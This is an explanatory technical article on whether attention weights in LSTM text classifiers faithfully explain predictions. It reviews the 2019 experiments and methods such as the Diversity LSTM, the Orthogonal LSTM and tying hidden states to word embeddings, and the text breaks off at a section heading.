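# Changing models and their training so that attention weights explain predictions

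## What would make an attention weight faithful, and why do ordinary ones fall short?

An attention mechanism is a component of a neural network that takes a weighted average of vectors, usually one for each word of a text, and learns during training how to set the weights. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio introduced it for machine translation in 2014, and within a few years most neural systems for language had one. Each word's weight is between 0 and 1, and the weights sum to 1, so researchers began to shade the heavily weighted words in a text and present the shading as an explanation of the output. In 2019, several experiments on ordinary text classifiers cast doubt on this practice, because researchers could often shuffle the weights, or replace them with quite different ones, and get nearly the same prediction. Some methods, including a few that predate those experiments,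 change the model or its training so that the weights explain more.

### From words to a prediction

Most of the experiments used one small architecture, a text classifier with a single attention layer. An embedding table turns each word $x_t$ into a vector $e_t$, and an encoder reads these vectors and produces a hidden state $h_t$ at each word's position. The encoder was usually a bidirectional LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads the text in both directions and keeps a running memory, so the hidden state at a word usually also carries information from other words.

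The attention layer gives each hidden state a score $s_t$. Two formulas are common, additive attention and scaled dot-product attention:

$$s_t = v^\top \tanh(W_1 h_t + W_2 q) \qquad\qquad s_t = \frac{h_t^\top q}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Here $v$, $W_1$ and $W_2$ are learned parameters, $d$ is the length of the hidden state, and $q$ is a query vector. In question answering the query is a hidden state that summarises the question. With a single text there is no question to encode, so $q$ is a learned vector or drops out of the additive formula altogether, as Bastings and Filippova (2020) explain in *The elephant in the interpretability room*. A softmax turns the scores into attention weights, the weights average the hidden states into a context vector $c$, and a linear classifier makes the prediction from $c$ alone:

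$$\alpha_t = \frac{\exp(s_t)}{\sum_k \exp(s_k)} \qquad c = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t \qquad \hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(W c + b)$$

A short rearrangement makes the later trouble easier to see. With two classes, the classifier needs only one number, the logit $w^\top c + b$, whose sign decides the label. Since the weights sum to 1, Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, could rewrite it as

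$$w^\top c + b = \sum_t \alpha_t \,(w^\top h_t + b)$$

The bracket is the logit the classifier would produce if position $t$ held all the weight, so the prediction is an average of per-position logits, weighted by attention. If one position in a film review has a logit of −3 and the rest are near 0, the prediction depends heavily on how much weight that position gets. But if every position has a logit between −2.9 and −3.1, the prediction stays in that range whatever the weights are.

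### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties that earlier work often conflated. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model relied on, and plausible if people find it convincing or it matches their own reasons, whether or not the model used those reasons.

Suppose nearly all the positive reviews in a review classifier's training data ended with "verified purchase", and the classifier learned to rely only on that phrase. A heat map that shades "superb" in a positive review is plausible, because most readers would accept it, but unfaithful, because deleting "superb" would not change the prediction. A heat map that shades "verified purchase" is quite implausible but faithful, and it is the one a developer needs because it exposes the defect.

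Plausible explanations can help people even when they are not faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that shades random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the maps that shade content words and would do better at their task, even though the shading is unrelated to how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore exclude both human judgement and user performance from tests of faithfulness. People who could judge an explanation's faithfulness by looking at it would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

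Papers define faithfulness differently. Tutek and Šnajder call an attention distribution faithful when most of its weight falls on words that a human reader would judge relevant to the task, which is plausibility in Jacovi and Goldberg's terms. Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020) tie the definition more closely to the model in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, where attention is faithful if a higher weight implies a greater impact on the prediction.

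For a weight on a word, that condition has two parts. The hidden state at the word's position has to matter to the prediction roughly in proportion to the weight, and it has to represent mainly that word. A model may meet the first part and fail the second. Few models will meet both perfectly, and Jacovi and Goldberg argue that researchers should ask how faithful an explanation is, and for which tasks and inputs, because a counterexample can nearly always be found. Researchers still use this graded view; *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts it along with the two definitions.

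### The findings of 2019

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) trained bidirectional LSTMs with attention on text classification, question answering and natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). They reasoned that weights that explain predictions should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and that different weights should produce different predictions.

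The agreement was weak. One measure Jain and Wallace compared with attention weights was the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as a word's input changes slightly. The rank correlation between attention weights and gradients averaged 0.37 on the IMDb film reviews, where 1 would mean identical rankings, and about 0.1 on a task of telling baseball posts from hockey posts. When they replaced the LSTM with a simple encoder that processes each word separately, the correlation rose to about 0.65 on both tasks, which suggests the encoder is a large part of the problem.

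Changing the weights often had little effect on the output either. In one negative film review, the trained model put heavy weight on the word "waste". Jain and Wallace found a different set of weights, concentrated on "was", that gave effectively the same prediction, and randomly shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006. But shuffling changed the output a good deal for patients whom the model classed as diabetic from their hospital notes, probably because a few words are almost enough to establish that diagnosis.

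Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, applied a weaker test, which ignored the words and checked only whether the weights rank the hidden states correctly by their effect on the output. They used topic and review-rating classifiers, many of which attend over sentences. In at least 84 percent of the test documents in each of four datasets, erasing the sentence with the highest weight left the predicted class unchanged. Erasing states in order of attention usually changed the prediction sooner than erasing them in random order. But in every model with an encoder, a gradient-based order changed the prediction first in at least 1.6 times as many documents as the attention order did. In models without an encoder, predictions changed much earlier, and attention generally did as well as gradients.

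Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the network that computes them and then searched for alternatives separately for each text, which left a lot of freedom in choosing the alternative weights. They also argued that attention offers one explanation among other possible ones, so finding another does not refute it. In their simplest experiment, they fixed all the weights at equal values. On the AG News articles, this changed the F1 score, a combined measure of precision and recall, from 0.964 to 0.960. This dataset is a poor test of what attention explains because attention contributes so little to performance on it.

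Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained whole models to copy the original predictions while keeping their attention as different as possible. On IMDb, the copy matched the original's F1 score of about 0.90 with substantially different weights. The alternatives were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found. To see which weights carried more information, Wiegreffe and Pinter used each set to guide a simpler network with no access to context. The original weights gave an F1 score of 0.905 on IMDb, equal weights 0.863, and the weights trained to differ 0.700. These results suggest that trained weights hold some information about which words matter, but that a model can reach the same predictions with other weights. The second finding is enough to rule out reading a heat map as the one true account of a prediction.

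It is less clear how far the problem extends beyond classifying single texts. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the same adversarial training failed to produce different attention distributions on question answering and inference. Bastings and Filippova note that equal weights badly damage a translation model, whereas random weights hardly hurt text classification.

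The benchmark *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) shows, in one set of models, that a more plausible explanation can be less faithful. It includes seven datasets with human rationales, the words or sentences that annotators marked as the reason for a label. Attention weights agreed with the annotators better than gradients did on six of the seven. But on all seven, removing the words that gradients ranked highest lowered the predicted probability more than removing the words with the most attention.

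### Four separate faults

Several different things can go wrong between a word and its weight, and a repair for one may leave the others untouched.

The hidden states may resemble each other. The context vector is a weighted average of them, so if they all point in nearly the same direction, any set of weights yields nearly the same context vector and prediction. Mohankumar and colleagues found that LSTM states do point in similar directions, as measured by conicity, the average cosine similarity between each state and the mean state.

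The states may also differ from one another without representing their own words. Serrano and Smith suspected that recurrent encoders take the signal from a few informative words and spread it across many positions. Their comparison supports this, since predictions changed after far fewer erasures when the encoder could see only two neighbours on either side. Mohankumar and colleagues found that punctuation received 28.6 percent of the attention on Yelp reviews while making up 11.0 percent of the tokens, and they similarly guess that the state at a full stop may hold a summary of the whole text. A high weight there could be accurate about the state and still mislead anyone who reads it as a weight on the full stop. Serrano and Smith also point out that earlier work on translation had found recurrent encoders shifting information so that attention landed one word off. The predictions of such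 a model could change greatly under any shuffling of its weights, even though the weights highlight the wrong words.

A third fault is that ordinary attention spreads weight over many positions. Softmax never outputs an exact zero, so every word of a long document gets some weight. Serrano and Smith often had to erase many tiny weights as well as the large ones before the prediction changed, even when a few large weights stood out. Part of the problem is the length of the resulting explanation. If the evidence is spread throughout the document, widely spread weights may be faithful, but an explanation made of several hundred words is too long for anyone to take in.

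The last fault is in the training: the usual loss rewards correct labels and has no term for explanation, so any weights that lead to the right label are good enough. Tutek and Šnajder add that classification gives the encoder no reason to preserve information about individual words. The loss can even favour odd weights. Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022), in *Is Attention Explanation?*, describe work by Bai and colleagues on "combinatorial shortcuts". If one adds meaningless tokens to every document, a model may come to treat some of them as signs of a positive or negative label, although they carry almost no information about it.

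| Fault | Repairs aimed at it | Where it comes up |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states resemble each other | Constrain or train the encoder to keep them apart | Does keeping hidden states apart make attention weights count? |
| Hidden states are not about their own word | Tie each state to its word; scale attention by a word score; select words before prediction | Does tying each hidden state to its own word make the weights about words?; Can a fixed score for each word improve attention-based explanations?; Does selecting words before prediction guarantee a faithful explanation? |
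| Weight spreads over many positions | Sparse attention, in which many weights are exactly zero; select words before prediction | Does sparse attention single out the words that matter?; Does selecting words before prediction guarantee a faithful explanation? |
| The task loss has no term for explanation | Attention supervision, which adds a loss pulling the weights towards a target such as a human rationale; training for stability | How is attention trained to match human rationales, and how well does it match?; Does matching human rationales change what the model relies on?; Does attention that resists small perturbations explain more? |

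### How researchers measure the result

Researchers have no agreed test of faithfulness, and they dispute whether some of the tests below detect faithfulness or only sensitivity to attention. The survey *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (Saha, Majumdar and Mitra, 2022), since extended to include papers from 2025, still calls the evaluation of explanations immature.

The permutation test shuffles the attention weights of a trained model and measures how far its output moves. Jain and Wallace keep the hidden states fixed, shuffle the weights 100 times for each text, and record the median change. They measure the change by total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new class probabilities:

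$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}, \hat{y}') = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |\hat{y}_i - \hat{y}'_i|$$

The distance runs from 0, for identical outputs, to 1. If a shuffle moves a two-class prediction from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.7 and 0.3, the distance is 0.2. A value near 0 means the prediction hardly depended on which state had which weight.

The erasure test removes words or hidden states in order of supposed importance. Serrano and Smith's version sets the largest attention weight to zero, rescales the rest to sum to 1, and runs the classifier on the new context vector, then continues down the ranking. The rescaling keeps the context vector from shrinking to a size that never occurred in the classifier's training. The usual result is the fraction of items erased before the predicted label first changes, which is called a decision flip. A good ranking flips the decision after few erasures, and a random ranking gives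 a baseline. Erasing hidden states tests whether the weights reflect the importance of the vectors they multiply, while deleting words from the input tests whether they reflect the importance of the words.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency use probabilities, so they register changes too small to flip a label. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of the class that the model predicts for the full text $x$, and let $r$ be the highlighted words. DeYoung and colleagues define

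$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \setminus r) \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(r)$$

where $x \setminus r$ is the text without the highlighted words and $p(r)$ is the probability, for the same class, when the model sees only those words. If the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.40 without them, comprehensiveness is 0.50, and higher is better. If it is still 0.85 with nothing else left, sufficiency is 0.05. Here lower is better, which is easy to forget. Attention gives every word a share, so one first has to choose a cut-off. DeYoung and colleagues either take as many top words as annotators marked on average in that dataset, or average the results over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent.

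Correlating attention with gradient scores compares it with a second estimate of importance. The plain gradient measures how sensitive the output is to a word's embedding. Multiplying it by the embedding estimates how much the word contributed to this prediction. Integrated gradients averages the gradient at several points on a straight line from an empty baseline to the actual input, because the gradient at the input alone can be close to zero even for an important word. Jain and Wallace compare rankings with Kendall's $\tau$. Mohankumar and colleagues prefer Pearson correlation, which compares the values themselves, because the order of the many near-zero words adds noise to a ranking. Kendall and Pearson figures are not interchangeable. Jain and Wallace do not treat gradients as the truth about a model.

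Overlap with human rationales measures plausibility. For methods that select specific words, DeYoung and colleagues compute a token-level F1 score, or count a highlighted passage as a match when it shares with a human-highlighted passage more than half of the words the two cover together. For continuous weights, they use the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when the words humans marked get the highest weights. A model that relied on "verified purchase" could score perfectly on all of these measures if its attention fell on "superb".

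## Does keeping hidden states apart make attention weights count?

In 2020 Mohankumar and colleagues proposed two ways to make hidden states less similar to each other, one built into the encoder and the other added to the training loss. Both made the predictions of small LSTM models depend much more on the attention weights. It is less clear whether the weights also became better at showing which words mattered, because neither method refers to the words.

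### Measuring how alike the states are

Both remedies are meant to lower conicity. For hidden states $h_1, \dots, h_n$ with mean $\bar h$, it is

$$\text{conicity}(H) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \frac{h_t^\top \bar h}{\lVert h_t\rVert\,\lVert \bar h\rVert}$$

The value lies between −1 and 1, and a value near 1 means that the states form a narrow cone around their mean. Chandrahas, Sharma and Talukdar (2018) introduced the measure in *Towards Understanding the Geometry of Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, for vectors that represent entities and relations. *Rotate2Think* (2026) uses it in work on language-model reasoning.

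To see why a narrow cone is a problem, write each state as the mean plus a deviation, $h_t = \bar h + d_t$. Because the attention weights sum to 1, the context vector becomes

$$c = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t = \bar h + \sum_t \alpha_t d_t$$

The context vector always includes the mean of the hidden states, and the attention weights affect only how the deviations from that mean are combined. For example, if two hidden states are (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give the context vector (1, 0.08), and swapping the weights gives (1, −0.08). The swap would reverse a heat map of the two words but barely change the classifier's input.

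In ordinary LSTMs, Mohankumar and colleagues measured average conicities from 0.43 to 0.77, depending on the dataset. Even random vectors have a conicity above zero, because each vector contributes to the mean it is compared with. For vectors of length 1, conicity is the length of the mean vector, and the mean of $n$ random directions has a length of about $1/\sqrt{n}$. The film-review sentences of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) average 19 words, by Jain and Wallace's count, so random states would have a conicity of about 0.23. Hospital notes in the Anemia dataset average 2,188 words, which gives 0.02. Mohankumar and colleagues measured 0.25 and 0.02 for the random vectors they used for comparison. A conicity of 0.20 is therefore no more than chance for a short sentence, but would indicate a strong shared direction in a long document. The ordinary LSTM was far above chance on both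 datasets, at 0.68 on SST and 0.46 on Anemia.

Still, the highest average cosine in the experiments, 0.77, corresponds to an angle of about 40 degrees between a state and the mean, so the states in these models were not nearly parallel. Conicity also leaves out the classifier, which may depend on some directions and not others. Suppose the two states are (10, 1) and (10, −1). Their conicity is 0.995, but if the classifier uses only the second coordinate, the two positions have logits of 1 and −1 and the attention weights decide the label. With states (1, 3) and (1, −3), conicity is only 0.32, but a classifier that uses only the first coordinate produces the same logit under any weights. Lower conicity allows attention to affect the prediction more, but whether it does in a trained model has to be tested.

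### The Orthogonal LSTM

The first remedy changes how the encoder computes its states. At each word, an ordinary LSTM updates its memory and produces a state, here called the raw state $\hat h_t$. The Orthogonal LSTM then adds up the earlier states and removes whatever part of the raw state lies along that sum:

$$m_t = \sum_{i<t} h_i \qquad\qquad h_t = \hat h_t - \frac{\hat h_t^\top m_t}{m_t^\top m_t}\, m_t$$

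Suppose, for example, that the states are two-dimensional, the first is (1, 0), and the raw second state is (1, 0.5). The sum of earlier states is (1, 0), so the update removes the whole first coordinate and leaves (0, 0.5). If the raw third state is (1, 1), the sum of earlier states is now (1, 0.5), the fraction in the formula is 1.5/1.25 = 1.2, and subtracting (1.2, 0.6) leaves (−0.2, 0.4). The updates lower the conicity of the three states from 0.95 to 0.59.

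The third state is orthogonal to the sum but only about 27 degrees from the second state. The update is therefore weaker than the Gram–Schmidt procedure, which would make every state orthogonal to every earlier one. That would be impossible for most hospital notes, because they have more than 256 states, and the 256-dimensional space used in most of the experiments allows only 256 mutually orthogonal directions.

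In an idealised case, the weaker condition is enough to lower conicity to chance level. If every state is orthogonal to the sum of those before it, the squared length of the total is the sum of the squared lengths, by Pythagoras's theorem. For $n$ states of equal length, conicity is then exactly $1/\sqrt{n}$. Real states differ in length, and their measured conicity was at or somewhat above the random baseline: 0.28 against 0.25 on SST, and 0.18 against 0.08 on the IMDb film reviews.

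The constraint affects how the LSTM processes the rest of the text as well as the states that attention averages. An LSTM uses each state in the computation for the next word, and here it uses the state after the subtraction.

### The Diversity LSTM

The second remedy leaves the LSTM alone and penalises conicity during training:

$$L = -\log p(y \mid x) + \lambda\,\text{conicity}(H)$$

Here $y$ is the correct label, $x$ the input, and $H$ the set of states that attention averages. (The paper's formula omits the logarithm, but the surrounding text describes a log-likelihood.) When the input is a passage with a question, the penalty applies only to the passage's states. Mohankumar and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.1 for natural language inference, 0.2 for questions about CNN news articles, and 0.5 for everything else.

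A penalty weight of 0.5 is strong. On IMDb, conicity fell from 0.69 to 0.08, which lowers the loss by about 0.31, as much as raising the probability of the correct label from 0.70 to 0.95 would. Unlike the Orthogonal LSTM, the Diversity LSTM can keep some similarity between states where this improves its predictions enough to outweigh the penalty.

### What changed in the tests

The experiments covered single-text classification, natural language inference, detecting whether two questions are paraphrases, and question answering. Mohankumar and colleagues count 12 datasets, or 14 if the three parts of bAbI, a collection of toy stories with questions, are treated as separate datasets. The encoder had one layer and read each text from left to right. All the models had the same attention layer and classifier.

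The penalty kept the hidden states apart. Conicity in the Diversity LSTM ranged from 0.04 to 0.24 across the 14 datasets and was below the random baseline on half of them. In the Orthogonal LSTM, it ranged from 0.07 to 0.33.

In the permutation test, shuffling the attention weights hardly changed the ordinary LSTM's output on several datasets, but it substantially changed the output of both modified models. Only the encoder or its training differed, so this is good evidence that similar hidden states were one cause of the insensitivity found in 2019, whether or not sensitivity to shuffling shows that the weights are faithful explanations.

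In the erasure test, which removed states in order of attention, the modified models generally changed their decision after fewer erasures than the ordinary LSTM did, except on two kinds of task. Paraphrase detection still needed many erasures, which Mohankumar and colleagues attributed to the task, since a model has to read the whole question to tell whether it matches another. In question answering, the ordinary LSTM already changed its decision after few erasures. Its attention tended to fall on the answer itself, which is usually a span of the passage, and the model couldn't produce the answer once those states were erased.

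#### Attention on words sufficient for the prediction

A further test looked at input words. For each classifier, Mohankumar and colleagues trained a second network to extract a short set of words $Z$ from which the classifier could still predict the label. The reward for this network was

$$R = p(y \mid Z) - \beta\,\lVert Z\rVert$$

where $\lVert Z\rVert$ is the length of the extract and $\beta$ sets the price of each word. These extracts are called rationales too, but no human marked them. They are words that suffice for the model, so attention on them bears on faithfulness more than on plausibility. Accuracy from the extracts alone stayed within 5 percent of accuracy from the full texts.

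Across the eight text-classification datasets, the share of attention on the extracted words was on average 53.5 percent higher, in relative terms, in the Diversity LSTM than in the ordinary LSTM. On IMDb, it rose from 0.47 to 0.76. Without one dataset of tweets about drug side effects, where the share rose from 0.28 to 0.76, the average increase is about 37 percent.

The length of the extracts also matters, because a longer extract would collect more attention even if the weights were uniform. IMDb showed a clear improvement, since the extracts became shorter while their share of attention grew. On the Amazon reviews, the share rose from 0.35 to 0.40, but the extracts grew from 16 to 24 percent of the text. If we divide the average share of attention by the average length, the extracted words went from 2.1 times their proportional share to 1.7 times. On Anemia, this ratio barely changed.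 So attention became more concentrated on the sufficient words in only six of the eight datasets.

#### Agreement with gradients

Attention also agreed better with gradients on 13 of the 14 datasets. The Pearson correlation rose from 0.55 to 0.79 on Yelp and from 0.43 to 0.77 on Amazon. Mohankumar and colleagues report an average relative increase of 65 percent. Much of that comes from the paraphrase data and the second bAbI task, where the correlations started at 0.19 and 0.16, so even a moderate gain is a large relative increase. The median increase is about 31 percent.

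The exception was SNLI, the natural language inference dataset, where the correlation with gradients fell from 0.58 to 0.51 and the correlation with integrated gradients fell from 0.38 to 0.26. On the tweets, the correlations went up, but so did the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. It rose from 0.08 to 0.12 for gradients and from 0.08 to 0.15 for integrated gradients, so by this measure attention moved further from both.

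Bastings and Filippova object to this kind of check altogether. If closeness to gradients makes attention a good explanation, they ask, why not use the gradients? The objection is hard to answer for a developer who only wants to know which words mattered, since computing gradients takes one extra pass through the model and no retraining. The comparison is still useful as a diagnosis because, unlike the permutation test, it compares attention with a measure that traces the computation all the way back to the words.

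#### Punctuation and human preference

The most visible change was that the Diversity LSTM put less attention on punctuation and, in the four sentiment datasets, more on adjectives. Punctuation's share of attention fell from 28.6 to 3.1 percent on Yelp and from 23.0 to 3.4 percent on the paraphrase data. On Amazon it fell from 34.0 to 13.8 percent, which is still more than the 10.5 percent of tokens that are punctuation. The attention on adjectives rose by an average of 49 percent, a relative increase.

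People preferred the Diversity LSTM's heat maps to the ordinary LSTM's. Fifteen computer science graduates compared the two on 200 examples from each of four datasets, and a majority vote of three annotators decided each example. They judged the Diversity LSTM's map the better explanation in 72.3 percent of cases on Yelp, 62.2 percent on SNLI, 88.4 percent on the paraphrase data and 99.0 percent on the first bAbI task. On Yelp, they preferred it much more often for leaving out unimportant words (89.5 percent) than for including all the necessary ones (64.9 percent), which fits the fall in attention to punctuation.

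These votes measure only plausibility. On SNLI, most of them went to the new maps even though attention agreed less with gradients than before.

### What it cost in accuracy

Mohankumar and colleagues describe the accuracy of the modified models as comparable to that of the ordinary LSTM. That description is fair for most of the classification datasets but too generous for some of the others. The table gives test accuracy in percent for 12 of the 14 datasets. Its last column is for a network with attention that processes each word separately, without context.

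| Dataset | Ordinary LSTM | Diversity LSTM | Orthogonal LSTM | No context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 81.79 | 79.95 | 80.05 | 80.05 |
| IMDb | 89.49 | 88.54 | 88.71 | 88.29 |
| Yelp | 95.60 | 95.40 | 96.00 | 92.85 |
| Amazon | 93.73 | 92.90 | 93.04 | 87.88 |
| Diabetes | 92.31 | 91.99 | 87.05 | 85.39 |
| Tweets | 87.02 | 87.04 | 83.20 | 80.60 |
| SNLI | 78.23 | 76.96 | 76.46 | 75.35 |
| Paraphrases | 78.74 | 78.40 | 78.61 | 77.78 |
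| bAbI, one fact | 99.10 | 100.00 | 99.90 | 42.00 |
| bAbI, two facts | 40.10 | 40.20 | 56.10 | 33.20 |
| bAbI, three facts | 47.70 | 50.90 | 51.20 | 31.60 |
| CNN | 63.07 | 58.19 | 54.30 | 37.40 |

The Diversity LSTM lost almost 5 points on CNN, about 2.5 on 20 Newsgroups (not in the table) and less than 2 on every other dataset. The Orthogonal LSTM was less predictable, losing about 9 points on CNN, 5 on Diabetes and 4 on the tweets, but gaining 16 on the bAbI questions that require two facts. If accuracy matters, the Diversity LSTM looks like the safer choice.

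The last column, for a network without context, helps in judging the repair. This network cannot mix words together, so its attention weights are about individual words by construction, and Jain and Wallace had already found that attention over such simple encoders agrees much better with gradients. On SST, the Diversity LSTM scored 79.95 and the context-free network 80.05, so anyone who wants interpretable attention on that dataset could drop the LSTM without lowering the score further. The margin on IMDb is also tiny. However, the Diversity LSTM was ahead of the context-free network by 5 points on Amazon and 2.5 points on Yelp, so it kept most of the benefit of context on those datasets while its weights came to matter more. In question answering, a context-free network is hardly usable, so only the Diversity LSTM is worth considering.

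Mohankumar and colleagues report only accuracy for the context-free network, so we don't know how its attention would have done in the erasure test or how the annotators would have judged it. That comparison would have been the most informative one on datasets like SST.

### Distinct states and their own words

The permutation and erasure tests address only the first of the two conditions for a faithful weight, that the state matters in proportion to its weight. Serrano and Smith say that their erasure test is for "a relatively low level of interpretability". Mohankumar and colleagues nevertheless conclude from the quicker decision flips that the weights explain the model faithfully. A more cautious reading is that the weights rank the states better than before.

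Conicity does not measure whether a hidden state represents its own word. The formula contains no embeddings or positions, so reassigning a sentence's states to its words in a different order would leave conicity unchanged. An encoder that passes each word's information to the next position, like the translation models in which attention landed one word off, could still have arbitrarily distinct states.

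Hidden states can have low conicity even if they point in only two directions. If half point one way and half the opposite way, their mean is close to zero, and so is their conicity. Something like this must happen to some degree when conicity falls below the random baseline, as it did on the paraphrase data (0.04 against 0.30), because the states have to cancel each other out more than they would by chance. That might be reasonable in a sentiment classifier, with praise on one side and complaints on the other. But the penalty would be just as low if a state's direction depended on the word's position in the sentence.

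However, subtracting what an LSTM's states have in common should leave more of the current word in each state. The shared part is probably mostly a running summary of the text, while the current word is new at each step. The sharp drop in attention to punctuation fits this account, if the states at full stops had been holding summaries of the text. The gradient correlations and the extracted words, which both concern input words, also fit it on most datasets.

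However, the Orthogonal LSTM removes only one direction out of 256 at each step, so a state can still carry plenty of information about earlier words in the other 255. The Diversity LSTM restricts only how similar the hidden states are on average. Deleting the most attended words from the text, running the encoder again, and measuring how much the prediction changed would have tested more directly whether the weights reflect the words themselves. Mohankumar and colleagues did not report such a test.

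Two years later, Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022) tested the conicity penalty in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*. They reasoned that if hidden states that are too close together make it hard to trace a prediction back to words, methods other than attention should have the same problem, and should agree with one another more once the states are kept apart. They compared four such methods, including integrated gradients, on four binary classification datasets, averaging over five training runs.

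With a bidirectional LSTM, the penalty raised the average Pearson correlation between methods from 0.65 to 0.90 on SST and from 0.52 to 0.98 on question classification. It rose only from 0.66 to 0.70 on telling subjective from objective sentences, and fell from 0.72 to 0.64 on IMDb. With DistilBERT, a small pretrained transformer, the correlation rose on two datasets and did not change appreciably on two others. The LSTM's F1 score dropped by 1 to 3 points, and some loss was expected because Jukić and colleagues chose the strongest penalty that lowered it by no more than 3 points on held-out data.

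Agreement is indirect evidence, as Jukić and colleagues acknowledge, because several methods can agree and be wrong. Still, the penalty's uneven results suggest that distance between states isn't all that matters. If it were, the penalty should have helped on IMDb, where the LSTM's states started out far more alike than chance. In the same experiments, another penalty, which pulls each state towards the embedding of its own word, raised the average correlation on all four datasets and in both models.

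## Does tying each hidden state to its own word make the weights about words?

Tying is a penalty that pulls each hidden state towards the embedding of its own word. Tutek and Šnajder introduced it in 2020, along with three other ways of keeping information about a word in the state at its position. In their single-layer LSTM classifiers, tying made predictions depend much more on the attention weights and lowered F1 by at most 1.7 points. The states also held far more information about their own words, which low conicity cannot guarantee. But the classifier can still respond to other information in a state, so tying brings the weights closer to being about words but doesn't guarantee that they are.

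### Leakage and blockage

In the doctoral thesis *Extending the recurrent neural network model for improved compositional modelling*, which develops the 2020 work, Tutek (2022) names two faults. In lateral information leakage, information from neighbouring positions overpowers what the current word contributes to its hidden state. In vertical information blockage, the LSTM's gates, which control how much of each input enters the memory and the output, erase the current word altogether.

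In the phrase "a superb cast", leakage would make the state at "cast" strongly positive because of "superb", even if one could still identify the word "cast" from that state. With blockage, one could no longer identify the word either. In both cases, the model could attend to "cast" and make a prediction that came from "superb".

### The prediction as an average of per-word logits

The effect of leakage on a prediction is visible in the logits. In a two-class model, the final logit is the attention-weighted average $\sum_t \alpha_t z_t$ of the per-word logits $z_t = w^\top h_t + b$. Although $z_t$ is called a per-word logit, it is computed from the hidden state $h_t$ and may depend little on the word itself.

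Suppose the last word of a four-word text carries the sentiment and has a weight of 0.85, while the other three have 0.05 each. If leakage has spread the sentiment to every hidden state, the per-word logits might be (3, 3, 3, 3.5). The final logit is their weighted average, 3.425, which gives a probability of 0.97 for the positive class. Uniform weights would give a logit of 3.125 and a probability of 0.96, so the attention weights make almost no difference to the prediction.

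Now suppose the first three states are neutral and the logits are (0, 0, 0, 3.5). The probability is 0.95 with the trained weights and 0.71 with uniform weights. The label still doesn't change, because none of the logits is negative. A shuffle that moves the weight of 0.85 to a neutral word lowers the probability further, to 0.54.

The formula also shows that a position contributes the product $\alpha_t z_t$, so its attention weight is only one of two factors. A weight of 0.85 on a state with a logit of zero adds nothing to the prediction. Sun and Lu (2020), in *Understanding Attention for Text Classification*, similarly separate a word's polarity score from its attention score. For transformers, *Contribution Weights* (2026) reports that raw attention weights predict a token's importance less well than a measure that also accounts for the vectors they multiply.

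### Four ways to keep the word in the state

Write $\hat h_t$ for the state that the LSTM produces and $e_t$ for the embedding of the word at that position. The two simplest changes put the embedding into the state directly, either by concatenation or by a residual connection, which adds it:

$$h_t = [\hat h_t ; e_t] \qquad\qquad h_t = \hat h_t + e_t$$

Concatenation and a residual connection both guarantee that the word's embedding reaches the attention layer, but the classifier can still ignore it. With concatenation, the per-word logit becomes $w_1^\top \hat h_t + w_2^\top e_t + b$, and training can leave $w_2$ small, so that the classifier relies on the LSTM part as before. With a residual connection, the same $w$ multiplies both parts, but leaked sentiment in $\hat h_t$ can still outweigh the embedding. Tutek and Šnajder treat these two methods as baselines.

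Tying leaves the architecture alone and adds a penalty on the squared distance between state and embedding, averaged over the $T$ words of the text:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \frac{\delta}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert h_t - e_t \rVert_2^2$$

They tried values of $\delta$ from 1 to 30. If the penalty reached zero, each state would equal its word's embedding. The model would then classify without context, and its attention weights would be about single words by construction. In practice, training trades the penalty off against the task loss, so the states keep some context.

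Some leakage can also remain. To raise a position's logit by $g$, the encoder has to move the state at least $g/\lVert w\rVert$ along the direction of $w$, which adds $\delta g^2/\lVert w\rVert^2$ to that position's share of the penalty. If the length of $w$ is 10, raising the logit by 3 requires a shift of only 0.3. Because the penalty covers all 300 dimensions equally but the classifier depends on only one direction, a state can stay near its embedding and still carry a good deal of sentiment from elsewhere.

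The fourth change gives the encoder a second task, masked-word prediction. It selects 15 percent of the words at random, replaces most of them with a mask token (a few become random words or stay as they are), and trains the encoder to recover the originals from the altered text. The score of a candidate word $v$ is the dot product of its embedding with the state at the masked position:

$$p(v \mid \tilde x) = \frac{\exp(h_t^\top e_v)}{\sum_u \exp(h_t^\top e_u)} \qquad\qquad L = L_{\text{task}} + \eta\, L_{\text{mask}}$$

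Here $\tilde x$ is the text with masked words and $\eta$ sets the importance of the extra task. The output layer shares its weights with the embedding table, and both stay frozen during training. Tutek and Šnajder did this because the model might otherwise find a way to discard the input. Tying and weight sharing both require hidden states and embeddings of equal length, so the LSTM has 150 units in each direction to match the 300-dimensional embeddings.

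The idea for masked-word prediction came from Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*. They found that the states of a transformer trained on masked words partly lose the identity of their own word in the lower layers and regain it in the top two. They infer that the recovered information comes from other words in the context. This is a doubtful basis for a remedy against leakage, because guessing a hidden word from its neighbours rewards the encoder for moving information between positions, even if the resulting state identifies the right word.

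### Shuffled and uniform weights

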